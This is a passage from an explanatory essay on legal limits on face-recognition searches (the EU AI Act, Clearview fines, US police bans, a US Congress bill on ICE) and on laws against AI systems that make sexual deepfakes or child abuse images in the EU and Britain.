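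2. preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
3. finding or identifying a suspect in a listed serious crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

Police may look only for particular people, and a court or independent authority must authorise the search. In an emergency they can start without authorisation and apply for it within 24 hours, but if it is refused, they must stop and delete the results. They must also notify regulators of each use. None of these exceptions is available in a country until its parliament has passed a law allowing it.

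These limits apply to a matching model trained on scraped photos in 2017 just as they do to a new one, but they cover only live identification. If an officer takes a still from a shop's camera and uploads it to a face-search service the next morning, the AI Act treats the search as high-risk but does not prohibit it. Police will need authorisation within 48 hours to search for a known suspect in this way, but not for the first identification of an unknown suspect from facts directly linked to the crime. That exception covers much of what police use services like Clearview for.

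Even this weaker rule does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for such high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Police forces with older systems usually have until August 2030. Until the duties apply, people depend mainly on data-protection law.

The definition of "live" matters in Hungary, which in 2025 let police use face recognition to identify people at banned assemblies, such as Budapest Pride. Attending a banned march is not one of the listed serious crimes, so live identification would be unlawful. Campaigners argued that the Hungarian checks were quick enough to count as live. A person in the crowd can't tell how soon the police will compare the pictures, so they can't easily prove a breach.

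### Penalties for using a scraped database

Clearview's European customers could not dispute, as Clearview did, that European law applied to them. After the press reported that Swedish officers had used the service, Sweden's data-protection authority, IMY, investigated the police. It fined them 2.5 million kronor (about €250,000) in 2021, according to its *Police unlawfully used facial recognition app*. The fine was roughly one four-hundredth of the combined European and British fines on Clearview, but IMY could inspect the police and order them to change their practices.

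IMY also ordered the police to train their staff, to ensure that Clearview erased the data they had disclosed to it, and, where confidentiality rules allowed, to inform the people affected. The erasure order applied only "to the extent possible", because it needed Clearview's cooperation. It covered only the data the police had sent, so full compliance would still have left Clearview with every Swedish face it had scraped. Finland's regulator reprimanded the Finnish police in the same year and told them to ask Clearview for a similar deletion. Neither deletion has been publicly confirmed.

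The penalties on police probably also helped to end Clearview's sales in the EU. Penalising users at least targeted police use of the app, which regulators could change. A Swedish officer who is forbidden to open the app cannot identify anyone with it, however many faces the database holds.

### Police bans in American cities and states

In 2019, San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its own departments from using face recognition. Its ordinance also covers information obtained from the technology, so an officer may not ask another police force for the result. Some states allow searches under conditions. Massachusetts generally requires a court order and sends police requests through a few named agencies, and Montana requires a warrant for most searches.

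The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers had nevertheless asked other agencies for help. San Francisco police had requested at least five searches since the ban, none of which produced a match, according to the department's summary. The department acknowledged that the requests broke the ordinance. In Austin, Texas, which restricted the technology in 2020, officers had received the results of at least 13 searches from police in neighbouring Leander. One officer who was sent a set of pictures replied that they showed the right man, who was later charged with assault.

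Something similar happened in New York, where police policy, not a law, limits most searches to official photographs. The news site THE CITY reported in 2025 that a fire marshal had used Clearview to help detectives identify a student protester. The Washington Post found that a private camera network in New Orleans had been sending officers live alerts about wanted people, although the city's rules allowed only much narrower searches. The police chief paused the alerts shortly before the article appeared.

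Police got around the bans in these cases, but the bans may still have reduced how often they searched. Five known requests in San Francisco and 13 in Austin, each over several years, are few compared with the 721 searches that British forces ran during one trial of Clearview. The comparison is rough because the places differ in size and in the crimes their police investigate, and the American figures include only documented searches. Still, an officer who has to ask a colleague in another city to run a search will probably search less often than one who has the app on their phone.

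Better wording alone cannot solve the problem, because San Francisco's ordinance already covered outside searches. An auditor who read only the department's software logs would have missed those searches, because the agency that ran each search held the record. A city could require officers to record every request to an outsider and suppress evidence from searches that broke the rules. Defence lawyers would then have a reason to look for breaches, provided prosecutors disclosed how the police had found a suspect.

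Bans on use are also easy to reverse. Virginia largely barred local police from using face recognition in 2021 and allowed it again, with conditions, a year later. New Orleans relaxed its ban in 2022, less than two years after passing it. When a legislature lifts such a ban, police can resume searching at once because the database still exists. If the database had been deleted, police would have to wait for a company to collect the faces again.

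### The bill on immigration agencies

The ICE Out of Our Faces Act, a bill in the US Congress, would combine a ban on use with a deletion requirement. Senators Edward Markey, Jeff Merkley and Ron Wyden and Representative Pramila Jayapal, all Democrats, introduced it on 5 February 2026. The bill would bar Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) from acquiring or using face recognition and other biometric identification (Office of Pramila Jayapal, *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use*, 2026).

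Ars Technica's *"ICE Out of Our Faces Act" would ban ICE and CBP use* (2026) quotes a clause in the bill that would forbid officers to use "information derived from a biometric surveillance system operated by another entity", so an ICE agent could not ask a sheriff to run a photo through such a system. The clause would also cover searches of Clearview's database, to which CBP bought a year's access in 2026, and of the government's own passport or visa photos, which a scraping ban does not affect.

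It is less clear how much data the agencies would have to delete. Ars Technica describes the duty as covering data collected from biometric systems in the past, which suggests scans and search results. The announcement from Pramila Jayapal's office refers to all data collected "for use in or by" such systems, which could also include the reference photos. Deleting those photos as well would make it much harder for a later government to restart the searches. EPIC (2026), which supports the bill, notes that ICE keeps the data for 15 years and gives people no way to opt out. If Congress banned the use without requiring deletion, a scan from 2026 could still be available in 2041.

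Individuals and state attorneys general could sue over violations. Lawsuits would work best for people whom an agent photographs in the street, because they know something has happened. If an analyst in an office searches for a match to someone's picture, that person might never find out.

The US Senate's *ICE Out of Our Faces Act* is unlikely to become law soon. The Senate read the bill twice and referred it to a committee, and no further step is publicly known. The bill lapses if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Even if it passed, Clearview would keep its database and could go on selling searches to other agencies.

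### The EU ban on sexual deepfake systems

The AI Act's new ban on systems that make sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The deepfake ban covers realistic video and audio as well as images, unless the person shown has explicitly consented.

The final text gives providers and users different duties. A provider may not market a system intended for such material, whatever its safeguards. A provider must add safeguards to other systems only if those systems can produce the material without "significant technical modification". A user breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of making the material, whether or not the provider added safeguards.

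The European Union explains in the recitals that the ban aims to control what people can do with the technical ability to generate images, and should not stop providers from developing it. It suggests safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its outputs and acting on reports of abuse. A provider can therefore keep an old model on sale without retraining it if other measures work well enough. Whether safeguards are adequate depends on the state of the art, so those that are good enough in 2026 may not be in 2028.

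A regulator can check such a rule without knowing anything about the training data, by sending the service requests and looking at the results. This is much easier than finding out whether a company has destroyed every copy of a model. But passing a test is not proof of safety. Suppose that 1,000 different requests all fail to produce a forbidden image. If the true success rate were 0.3%, the chance of seeing no successes would be

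$$0.997^{1000}\approx 0.05$$

so the regulator could rule out a higher rate with about 95% confidence, but not a lower one. A service that received 100,000 similar requests a month might still produce up to 300 such images. Real offenders also share the wordings that work, so their success rate could be higher than the regulator's.

The law applies to any provider that puts a system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That should worry a large AI company with European customers, but it will worry the anonymous owner of a "nudify" website much less, for the same reasons that PimEyes could ignore a German regulator.

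The AI Act is also poorly suited to regulating people who download a model and run it at home. It mostly excludes purely personal use, so criminal law is more likely than the Act to apply to a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate. The Act distinguishes an AI model from an AI system, which needs further parts such as a user interface, so someone who posts only a model's weights could argue that they have not supplied a system. That argument is weakened by the recitals, which say a provider's corrective measures should take account of how it released the system, including as open source.

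*AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital-rights group EDRi, criticizes lawmakers for rushing the ban into a bill meant to simplify the AI Act, although the act has its own procedure for reviewing prohibited practices. A slower process might have dealt more clearly with model weights on their own, but the act's scraping ban went through the ordinary process and still left existing databases to other laws.

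### The British offence of possessing a model

Britain has gone further for models built to produce child abuse images. *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 72* (2026) makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer an image generator "made or adapted" for that purpose, punishable by up to five years in prison. The definition covers programs, services and "information in electronic form", so it includes model weights on their own. According to the government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the offence will also apply in Scotland and Northern Ireland.

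Making and holding abuse images was already illegal, but holding a model specialised to generate them was not. Offenders take ordinary image generators, train them further on abuse images or on pictures of one child, and sell the resulting models. The factsheet describes a web page with links to models of 128 named victims. Nobody can recall these files once people have copied them, but under the new offence police could prosecute each person who keeps one, even if they find no images on that person's computer.

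A possession offence gives people a continuing reason to delete. If a holder had a 1% chance of being caught each year, keeping the file for five years would carry a risk of

$$1-0.99^{5}\approx 4.9\%$$

and deleting it would stop the risk from growing. The real chance is unknown and depends on how often police search computers for other reasons. Finding a model automatically is also harder than finding known pictures. The factsheet describes a scan that takes about 15 seconds to check a traveller's device, but it looks only for images that police already have on file. A list of model hashes would help until offenders trained their copies a little further.

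The offence deliberately excludes general-purpose models. The government says it will not criminalise AI developers and is aimed at people who optimise a model for abuse. A person can therefore lawfully keep a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 but cannot lawfully use it to make abuse images. Prosecutors will have to prove what a model was made or adapted for, perhaps from its training pictures, its file name or a seller's advertisement. That may be difficult if the offender trained the model only on legal pictures.

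Hosting sites are protected if they didn't know what a user had uploaded, but they must remove the file promptly once they know. Someone who receives a model without asking for it has a defence if they don't keep it for an unreasonable time. The government can also authorise organisations to hold such models for testing. The offence covers acts abroad by British nationals and companies. It applies to British buyers, though it may not reach a foreign seller with no link to Britain.

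*Crime and Policing Act 2026, Part 5* (2026) still marked the offence as not yet in force in late August 2026, and no later start date is publicly known. A companion provision, *Purported intimate image generators*, criminalises making or supplying tools for creating fake intimate images of people in general. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on the companion provision in October.

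The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that looks for abuse images online, found more AI-generated ones in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. It identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025. According to the government's factsheet, that was an increase of 26,385%, which implies only 13 videos in 2024. These numbers can't show the effect of the possession offence, which was not in force. They suggest that banning the images has not stopped people from making them, although the count also depends on how hard the charity looks.

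### Why hosted services are easier to restrict

Whether a rule on use can be enforced depends heavily on where the system runs. When a company hosts a model, each request passes through its computers, so the company can refuse or record the request, close the customer's account, block a whole country or change a filter for everybody overnight. A regulator that can reach the company can therefore affect all its users with one order. The European Union makes a similar distinction in its deepfake rules, suggesting that providers with "effective control" over a system could track and report misuse.

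Downloaded weights have none of these points of control, so police have to enforce the rules one user at a time, often without logs. This is why a possession offence makes more sense for a small image generator than for a chatbot that runs only on its maker's servers.

Face search is easier to control, because even an officer with a free matching model needs access to Clearview's servers or another large collection of face photos to identify a stranger. Clearview could cut off a police force as easily as it deactivated its private users in 2020. This control is lost if a customer has its own collection, as governments do, or if the database is stored on each user's phone.

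A hosted service abroad falls between the two. Hamburg's regulator could not make PimEyes answer a letter, but European authorities might still pressure the payment companies, advertisers and internet providers it relies on. This would not delete the database, and determined users could probably still reach the site through a foreign connection, but it would keep out many casual users, such as someone who wants to look up a stranger they saw on a train.

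### Combining limits on use and on data

Bans on use and deletion rules fail in different ways, which is a good reason to have both. A ban on use depends on somebody noticing forbidden searches, whereas once a person's face has been deleted from the database, a search for them fails even if nobody notices it. But deletion rules don't affect photos that a government holds lawfully, and for those a limit on use is the main protection.

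Suppose that without any rules police would run N searches for people in a scraped database, that a ban on use fails to prevent a share s of them, and that each remaining search has a chance c of finding the person. The expected number of identifications is

$$N\times s\times c$$

If the ban prevents 80% of searches and deletion halves the chance of a match, identifications fall by 90%. This holds only if both measures affect the same searches. The European rules on Clearview restrict police in Europe, but American agencies can keep searching a database that still contains European faces, so neither measure has much reduced identifications of, for example, Swedes at the American border.

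Penalties on users can also weaken the incentive to collect data. Clearview collects photos of faces because governments pay to search them, so it loses possible revenue whenever a country forbids its police to buy such searches. Public agencies could go further and refuse to buy from any supplier that cannot show where its reference photos came from. This would give the advantage to companies with lawful data rather than to whoever scraped first.

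Limits on use can also take effect sooner than deletion orders. Britain's deletion order was still before the courts more than four years after the regulator issued it. A police chief can withdraw officers' access to a database in an afternoon, which would give people whose faces are in it some protection while the company appealed the deletion order.
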